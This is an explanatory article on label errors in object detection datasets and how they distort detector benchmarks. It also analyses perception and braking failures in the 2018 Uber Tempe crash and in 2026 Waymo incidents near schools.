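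The COCO figures are hard to reconcile. If the new labels lack 6.1% of the objects, the old ones should lack about a third of them, not 13.1%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image in their sample, while the new labels average 10.3 over all images, so the experts may have counted dense scenes less thoroughly.

### Missing, misplaced and wrongly classed

Penquitt and colleagues matched each new box with the old ones. They called an object missing if its IoU with every old box was at most 0.1, and misplaced if it had no match but had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an old box. They recorded a wrong class if the boxes had an IoU above 0.7 but the classes differed. A stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 0.8. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of the number of old labels.

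| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Missing labels are the most common error in all four datasets when the count includes small and doubtful objects. Without those objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing labels in every dataset except Cityscapes. The two errors are also hard to tell apart in crowds, where an unlabelled pedestrian may overlap a neighbour's box so much that the missing label is counted as a misplaced box.

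Class names improved little, if at all. In a separate check, experts found wrong classes about as often in the new labels as in the old ones, at 1 to 4%.

### Gaps that the datasets' makers intended

KITTI's makers marked some areas of the images as "don't care". They left objects in these ignore regions unlabelled on purpose, and the benchmark does not count detections there as errors. The new annotators labelled everything in these regions. The next table, calculated from the counts that Penquitt and colleagues publish, removes one group of objects at a time.

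| KITTI objects without an old label | Number | Relative to old labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Also at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |
| Also with a class probability of at least 0.8 | 397 | 1.0% |

About 71% of the missing objects are in "don't care" regions, so 57.4% is not a fair error rate for KITTI. The stricter figure of 2.4% in the previous table still includes these regions, and it falls to 1.0% without them. But a 40-pixel limit excludes people who matter to a driver, such as an adult 50 metres away, who is 34 pixels tall with the camera assumed earlier. KITTI's own difficulty levels use limits of 25 and 40 pixels, so 4.7% is probably the best estimate of the labels missing by the dataset's own standard.

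COCO's annotators could likewise draw one box around a dense group, whereas the new annotators labelled each member. The number of labelled people rose from 11,004 to 16,667, books from 1,161 to 3,218 and carrots from 371 to 2,039. Leaving one carrot in a pile without its own box is hardly a mistake. Other counts fell, including trucks by 21% and televisions by 40%, which suggests that the two groups of annotators also disagreed about what belongs in a class.

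Cityscapes also has group labels, which the comparison leaves out. This helps explain why the number of bicycles in its validation images rose from 1,175 to 1,872. The number of cars fell from 4,667 to 4,074 because the new dataset omits objects whose class remained too uncertain.

A deliberate gap in the labels can still harm a detector if the training program treats "don't care" regions as background. The EuroCity Persons experiment showed this for that dataset's ignore regions.

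### Old detectors on new labels

Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on both the old and the new labels. For KITTI and Cityscapes, they trained three of them on the old labels: RT-DETR-L (a query-based detector), YOLOv8-L and Faster R-CNN. The other three, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT, find objects from text prompts and were not trained on either dataset's labels. The AP values are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the new labels include only objects with a class probability of at least 0.8.

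| Detector | KITTI, old | KITTI, new | COCO, old | COCO, new | Cityscapes, old | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 52.4 | 47.2 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
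| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

On PASCAL VOC, all six detectors lost between 3.6 and 7.0 points. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking as largely stable, which is fair for COCO, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first.

The training labels certainly affect RT-DETR-L's score. When Penquitt and colleagues trained the detector on the new KITTI labels, it gained 34.1 points on the new test labels and lost 44.0 on the old ones. But omissions learned from the old labels may not explain all of its 51-point fall, because the two sets of labels also differ in how annotators drew boxes and assigned classes.

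By a rough calculation that is not from the study, omitted labels explain at most a little over half of RT-DETR-L's drop in AP on the new KITTI labels. KITTI's public labels cover only its training images, so Penquitt and colleagues split these into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for testing. Averaged over the seven classes, the old labels in the test images contain 60% as many objects as the new ones. If RT-DETR-L performed as before on that 60% and missed every other object, its AP would fall by about 31 points, from 78.5 to about 47. It actually fell by about 55 points, to 23.4, on the full set of new labels, which includes those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The omissions may explain even less of the drop, because the detector might have missed some tiny objects even with perfect training labels.

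Only about 1,200 of the 22,710 missing objects were at least 40 pixels tall, yet RT-DETR-L's AP for large objects (more than 96 by 96 pixels in area) fell from 80.2 to 44.4. Misplaced boxes are another likely cause of the drop. According to *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026), KITTI's boxes may show where annotators expected an object to be instead of its visible extent, and annotators treated hidden parts differently from image to image. A detector that learned to reproduce such boxes would score lower against tight new ones.

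Grounding DINO's results support this explanation. Its AP rose from 36.2 to 67.5 for large objects but slipped from 21.4 to 20.5 for small ones. It gained 6 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 15 points at 0.75. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that labelling more objects turned false detections into correct ones. That probably contributed, but if it were the main reason, small objects should have gained the most. Better-fitting boxes explain the pattern more easily.

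The choice of class definitions adds further uncertainty. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI, so they wrote one after inspecting the images, and they dropped the class "misc" because its labels were inconsistent. Relabelling the test images raised the number of "person sitting" objects from 40 to 229. Because each remaining class counts equally in the mean, defining this one rare class differently could shift the overall score by several points.

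Learned omissions therefore probably explain part of the fall on KITTI, but no one can yet say how much. A better test would start with the new labels, delete only those for objects missing from the old labels, and train a detector on the rest, so that box placement and class rules stay the same.

### How gaps in a test set hide misses

Suppose 100 pedestrians are visible in a set of test images and 58 of them have boxes, which is close to the share of objects that the experts found to be labelled in KITTI when counting the whole image. Detector A finds 52 of the labelled pedestrians and 6 of the unlabelled ones. Its recall on the benchmark is 52 out of 58, or 90%, but its true recall is 58%. The benchmark counts the 6 unlabelled pedestrians it found as false detections. Detector B finds fewer labelled pedestrians but many more unlabelled ones.

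| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pedestrians found, of 58 | 52 | 48 |
| Unlabelled pedestrians found, of 42 | 6 | 30 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 83% |
| True recall | 58% | 78% |
| Measured precision | 90% | 62% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

A scores higher on both of the benchmark's measures, although B finds 20 more people. A detector trained on labels with the same gaps as the test set is likely to resemble A. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best would therefore tend to choose detectors that repeat the annotators' omissions.

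Ignore regions solve only half of this problem. If all 42 unlabelled pedestrians stood in such regions, the extra finds would no longer count as errors, and both detectors would have a measured precision of 100%. Measured recall would stay at 90% for A and 83% for B, so A would still score higher, and the unlabelled pedestrians it missed would not count against it.

An engineer can discover such a gap without relabelling a whole dataset, because a carefully labelled random sample of test images is enough to estimate true recall. The experts' 600 KITTI images gave the share of missing objects to within about 1.3 percentage points.

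### Searching for label errors with a detector

Software can narrow the search by comparing a detector's output with the labels. An unlabelled pedestrian may show up as a detection that matches no label, but so does every litter bin mistaken for a person. Penquitt and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on KITTI with a very low detection threshold. The unmatched detections covered almost every label error, but only 1.8% of them pointed to one. By that rate, a person would have to check roughly 1.7 million boxes, or about 230 per image. The methods they compared try to put the real errors near the top of that list:

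- **Ranking by confidence** sorts unmatched detections by their confidence score.
- **Loss inspection** calculates the detector's loss for individual objects. If the detector gives a region a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian and the labels make it background, the classification loss is 2.30, which flags the region for checking.
- **ObjectLab** rates how reliable an image's labels seem overall. In this test, the program multiplied each detection's score by one minus that rating. A detection with a score of 0.6 in an image rated 0.2 gets 0.48 and ranks above one with a score of 0.9 in an image rated 0.7, which gets 0.27.
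- **MetaDetect** trains a second classifier to predict whether a detection is correct. It flags detections that this classifier considers correct but that match no label.

The table gives the results on KITTI. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Each row uses the cut-off that maximises F1. The last column covers only large, clear errors, as in the stricter count above.

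| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 28.8% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 36.9% | 25.4% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 40.7% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 22.9% | 7.2% |

The simplest method did best on all four datasets when small errors counted. With its cut-off, a person would check about 34,000 candidates in KITTI and find about 19,000 of the 31,000 errors. MetaDetect did better on KITTI's large, clear errors.

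Loss inspection was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it needs a two-stage detector. It used Cascade R-CNN, trained on the faulty labels, while the other methods used Grounding DINO. When all four used Cascade R-CNN, their F1 scores on KITTI were between 22.9% and 29.3%. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than how its output was ranked. Cascade R-CNN's unmatched detections missed 38% of the label errors, but only 5% of the large, clear ones. This could be because the detector learned the omissions in its training labels, or because small objects are harder to detect in general.

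### Why artificial errors are easier to find

According to Penquitt and colleagues, these methods had performed well in earlier tests with artificial errors. One reason for the difference may lie in the score formula from the PASCAL VOC section. If researchers delete 20% of the boxes at random, the detector still gives unlabelled pedestrians a score of about 0.80, which places them at the top of the list. In the earlier example of systematic omissions, distant pedestrians scored only 0.40, so they would rank among the litter bins. The faulty labels may affect MetaDetect twice, because its second classifier also learns from them which detections are correct.

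Real errors can also be much rarer than artificial ones. Suppose a method catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 5% of correct ones. If 30% of 1,000 labels are wrong, it flags 270 real errors and 35 correct labels. If only 1% are wrong, it flags 9 real errors and about 50 correct labels, so most of the checking is wasted.

Sieberichs and colleagues observed both problems when they tested a method that needs no training on the faulty labels. It cuts out the contents of each box, turns them into features with an existing network, and finds the ten most similar cut-outs. If their labels differ from the box's label, the method flags the box. In a first test on CIFAR-10, the F1 score reached 0.91 when 40% of the labels were randomly wrong. At low error rates, the method flagged too many correct labels. When each class was always mislabelled as the same wrong class, performance fell at high error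 rates because similar images had the same wrong label.

On detection datasets, the method found wrong classes reliably but had trouble with misplaced boxes. It cannot find missing labels, because without a box there is nothing to cut out. This is a serious limit, since missing labels made up 3,215 of the 3,281 errors corrected in the cleaned version of PASCAL VOC that Sieberichs and colleagues used. Of the rest, 53 were misplaced boxes and only 13 were wrong classes.

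### The earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians

Some of the same researchers had already relabelled KITTI's pedestrians for *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. They compared old and new labels in 1,497 images, where the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. Outside "don't care" regions, they found 206 pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, with a probability of at least 0.8, whose old label was missing or inaccurate. Dividing 206 by the sum of 206 and 896 gives the reported error rate of 18%. With no limits on size or region and a minimum probability of 0.5, the number rises to 862 and the rate to 49%.

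The 18% includes badly fitted labels as well as missing ones. Of the 206 pedestrians, 97 had no overlapping box and 109 had one that fitted badly. The study presents 18% as a minimum, but applying a stricter limit of 40 pixels to its counts leaves 129 errors, or about 13%. The study also found 85 old boxes that did not contain a pedestrian.

The researchers then tested how many of these errors a detector could help to find. With "don't care" regions included, there were 330 errors at the 25-pixel limit. YOLOX's detections covered at most 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN's at most 260, so at least 44% and 21% went undetected. When smaller pedestrians were also counted, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. Ranking the detections better cannot recover the missed errors, because the detector never proposed a box for them.

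People must still confirm each candidate, and hasty checking can make the labels worse. The cheapest procedure, which asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. The most careful one asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected about 48 answers per box.

With fewer votes, chance is more likely to push an ambiguous shape over the labelling threshold. Suppose 70% of all annotators would call a blurred shape a pedestrian, and the rule requires 80% agreement. The shape should stay unlabelled, but it would pass the threshold 31% of the time with 11 randomly chosen annotators and about 6% of the time with 44. Extra votes cannot correct a bias that all annotators share, such as the habit of accepting a proposed class.

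### 3D boxes in the wrong place

Labels for lidar data can be wrong even when every object has a box. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. Datasets usually give all the boxes in a scan the same reference time. If an annotator fits a moving object's box to points that the lidar measured before or after that time, the box is in the wrong place.

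In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found 3D boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. In one Argoverse 2 scene, the box fitted points measured 30 milliseconds after the reference time. If the object was moving at 30 metres per second, the box would be 0.9 metres too far forward.

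Their correction method estimates each object's position, heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration throughout a recording. It uses these estimates to shift every lidar point to where it would have been at the reference time. It then searches for boxes that contain as many of the shifted points as possible, have sides close to the points, and together follow a physically plausible path. By the researchers' own measures, this improved box quality by more than 17%.

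Even a moderate shift in a labelled box can affect a detector's score. If a box 4.5 metres long is 0.9 metres too far forward, its IoU with the correct box is 0.67. With a shift of 2.5 metres, the IoU is 0.29, so a detector that places the car correctly would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5. Justo Miro and colleagues report that the label errors changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically gains over its predecessor.

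These errors are systematic because they depend on how fast an object moves. They are far larger for fast vehicles than for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, who covers only 15 centimetres during a scan. If annotators consistently fit boxes to late points, a detector may learn to place fast cars too far forward, and those positions would be scored as correct against test labels with the same error.

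## The 2018 Tempe crash: from a perception error to a late braking decision

Relabelled datasets show a detector's errors but not how a car responds to them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed that response in its investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

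According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her. But its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, and the car did not brake for her.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radar, lidar and cameras. Its software combined their data, sorted each detected object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other) and predicted where it would go. The table shows these steps for Herzberg as she walked from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road.

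| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
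| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car's initial loss of speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. It was approaching a planned right turn.

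The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted at first that she would stay where she was.

The assumed goals caused a separate error. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, it consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle and could build up a record of her positions, but it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, next to the car. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. When it reclassified her as "other", it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

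Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. This estimate is not the NTSB's, but it suggests that a tracker which ignored her class and extended her movement in a straight line would have predicted that she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

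The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated people crossing outside crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The operators' training included motorised dummies that moved into the road. The median at the crash site had brick paths that looked like walkways, next to signs that prohibited crossing.

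The report gives two explanations for why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to one passage, she was not near a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. According to another, the software could identify pedestrians in general but did not expect them to jaywalk, and its wrong classifications of her were a failure of recognition. Better training labels would not have helped if the design ruled out pedestrians away from crosswalks. If recognition failed, a shortage of correctly labelled people with bicycles is one of several possible causes.

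A person pushing a bicycle is hard to label with a short list of classes, because she moves like a pedestrian but much of her outline is the bicycle. If annotators label such people inconsistently, a detector may learn to split its probability between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". None of the NTSB's findings concerns how Uber labelled its training images, so this remains a hypothesis about the Tempe crash.

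### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

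After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

The following calculation is not from the report. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when its software detected the emergency. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber let braking build up faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. To stop in time within the original limits, the software needed to detect the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact. It did so one second too late, because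 at 2.2 seconds it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

### Findings on the operator and the company

A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

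The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. It did too little to prevent automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The agency listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors.

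In its findings on the software, the NTSB cited the failure to manage known limits in classification and path prediction, and the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It did not attribute the crash to training labels.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking in time to prevent it. But Uber had also changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake without the one-second delay. The simulation therefore cannot isolate the effect of better recognition.

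### How missed detections delay braking

In Tempe, the car detected the pedestrian but misused the detection. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the delay starts earlier because the tracker has to wait longer for the matching detections it needs. The arithmetic in this part is illustrative and does not come from a source.

Suppose a tracker needs three detections in five frames to confirm a pedestrian. If the detector finds her in each frame with probability 0.9, and the frames are independent, the tracker has a 99% chance of confirming her within five frames. If the probability is 0.4, that chance falls to 32%, though it rises to at least 78% over 20 frames.

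A systematic miss recurs in every frame, so tracking does not average it out. If a detector always finds 40% of distant pedestrians and never finds the other 60%, its average detection rate is the same as before, but the tracker will confirm only 40% of these pedestrians, however many frames it processes. In the earlier example, where annotators omitted 60% of distant pedestrians, the tracker would confirm none, because none passed the detection threshold.

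Real frames lie between these extremes, but neighbouring ones are far from independent. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) moves 1.3 metres between frames recorded at ten per second. A pedestrian 50 metres away looks less than 3% larger in the next frame, so whatever caused a miss in the first will probably cause one in the second.

A distant pedestrian eventually appears large enough to detect as the car approaches, but there may be too little road left to stop. At the Tempe car's speed of 19.8 metres per second, the car needs 28 metres to stop under firm braking. If the detector first finds her at 30 metres, the third detection comes at least 0.2 seconds later, when she is at most 26 metres away.

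At 13.4 metres per second, a half-second delay like the one in the street example adds 6.7 metres to a braking distance of about 12.8 metres. With a pedestrian 12.8 metres ahead, the car stops in front of her if it brakes immediately, but hits her at about 22 mph if it brakes half a second later.

### What other sensors can and cannot rescue

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they can detect people whom a camera cannot see well. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she is visible in the forward cameras' recordings only for the last two seconds. The extra sensors gave the software more than three additional seconds, but that time was lost because the software misclassified her and predicted the wrong paths for her.

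A second sensor helps less when it misses the same people as the first. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 100 out of 1,000 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both will miss only about 10 of the same pedestrians. But if each detector's misses include the same 80 pedestrians, of a kind neither has learned to find, adding the second sensor can prevent at most 20 of the first one's 100 misses.

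Shared labels can create this kind of overlap. The same 3D boxes can train both a camera detector and a lidar detector. If annotators or labelling software left out people with few lidar points, both detectors learn from the same omissions, even though some of those people may be clearly visible in the camera images. Better labels can't remove all of the overlap, because a van that hides a child from the camera will usually block the lidar too.

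Sensor fusion, the combination of data from several sensors, also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. In the example with independent misses, a car that reacts when either detector reports a pedestrian would miss 10 people in 1,000, while one that waits for both would miss 190. But a car that reacts to either detector also reacts to false alarms from both, which is the problem Uber tried to control with action suppression.

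A backup is most useful when it does not depend on the main system's interpretation. The 2025 paper *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tested a monitor that predicts collisions from a planner's internal features. The monitor had more trouble with collisions involving objects the planner had missed. For the planner UniAD, it caught only 12.5% of these at a 10% false-alarm rate. The features still held some information about missed objects, so the monitor did not fail completely.

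Volvo's own emergency braking system could have been a more independent backup in Tempe, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

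A lidar can also detect a solid object on the road without identifying it. Emergency braking based on such measurements needs no class labels, but it still needs a prediction of how the object will move. Uber's software had detected an object and classified it as "other" long before the impact, but predicted that it would stay still.

### Metrics that weigh a miss by its effect

Average precision does not account for salience. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the car's plan.

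Planning KL-divergence (PKL) scores a detector by how much its errors change a planner's predictions. The planner is a neural network that takes a map and boxes marking the objects around the car, and predicts the probability that the car will be at each place at each moment over roughly the next four seconds. It is run once with the labelled boxes, giving probabilities P, and once with the detector's boxes, giving probabilities Q. PKL is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all places and moments, so a perfect detector scores zero.

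A simplified example with invented numbers reduces the plan to two choices.

| Missed object | Brake or continue, with the labelled boxes | Brake or continue, with the object missing | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child stepping into the road | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 2.38 |
| Parked car far ahead | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.96 | 0.001 |

Both misses would lower recall equally, but the child costs about 2,000 times as much under PKL.

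Philion and colleagues tested this on nuScenes by deleting five vehicles at a time from each scene. PKL rose more when the deleted vehicles were close or fast, whereas the dataset's standard score hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of detection errors that the two measures ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the error that PKL ranked as worse. The errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, so this is modest support.

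Like average precision, PKL does not penalise a detector for missing a pedestrian who has no box in the labels. It may penalise the detector for finding her, because the planner then brakes for someone who is unlabelled. The planner in the 2020 study also receives the boxes without their classes, so a detector that put a correct box around Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle would not be penalised.

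The scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that they are comparable only if they come from the same one. If the planner is built on Uber's assumption that nobody crosses away from a crosswalk, failing to detect such a person hardly changes its plan, and the miss will be scored as harmless.

Later metrics estimate danger in other ways. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance and size with the damage a collision could cause. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error, without running a full planner. For example, a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second needs to brake at 3 metres per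 second squared to stop within 30 metres. To stop within 10 metres, it needs to brake at 9 metres per second squared, which is harder than the firm braking assumed here.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that counts only visible objects that matter to the vehicle's plan. A child behind a parked van would not count until she came into view, although a careful driver would slow down before then.

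### The Waymo collision of January 2026

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. A driverless Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

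Waymo said its technology "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and its own model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirmed the initial speed and the braking, but its preliminary account does not give the time of detection or the impact speed.

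If Waymo's figures are right, its car braked with very little time to react, whereas Uber's car in Tempe had more than five seconds and did not brake. With firm braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. If the detector had needed another half second, the car would have travelled 3.8 metres before braking and hit the child at 17 mph. By the same arithmetic, Waymo's car braked about 0.3 seconds sooner than the company's model driver would have.

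Fast detection does not show that the car was driving cautiously enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes slightly more distance than stopping completely from 15. By Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked at the same place would have stopped just short of the point of impact. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

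The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is examining this question. Its investigation, opened with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

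### What recalls and investigations say about causes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In December 2025, the company filed a recall for what it described as a software issue. It had already updated the affected vehicles in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update. In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

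In one of those incidents, a person made the recognition error while the car was on the road. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the car sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The answer resembles a wrong label, but it affected a single decision rather than the training of a network.

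Another recall, in June 2026, covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, a report for a Los Angeles television station).

Neither these accounts nor the NTSB's findings on Tempe trace a failure on the road to training labels. This does not rule labels out, because "software issue" could include a network trained on faulty labels, and several of the investigations are still open. To establish such a cause, investigators would need the training images and labels as well as the car's recordings. They could then correct the suspect labels, retrain the network with no other changes, and replay the recordings to see whether the car would have braked sooner.
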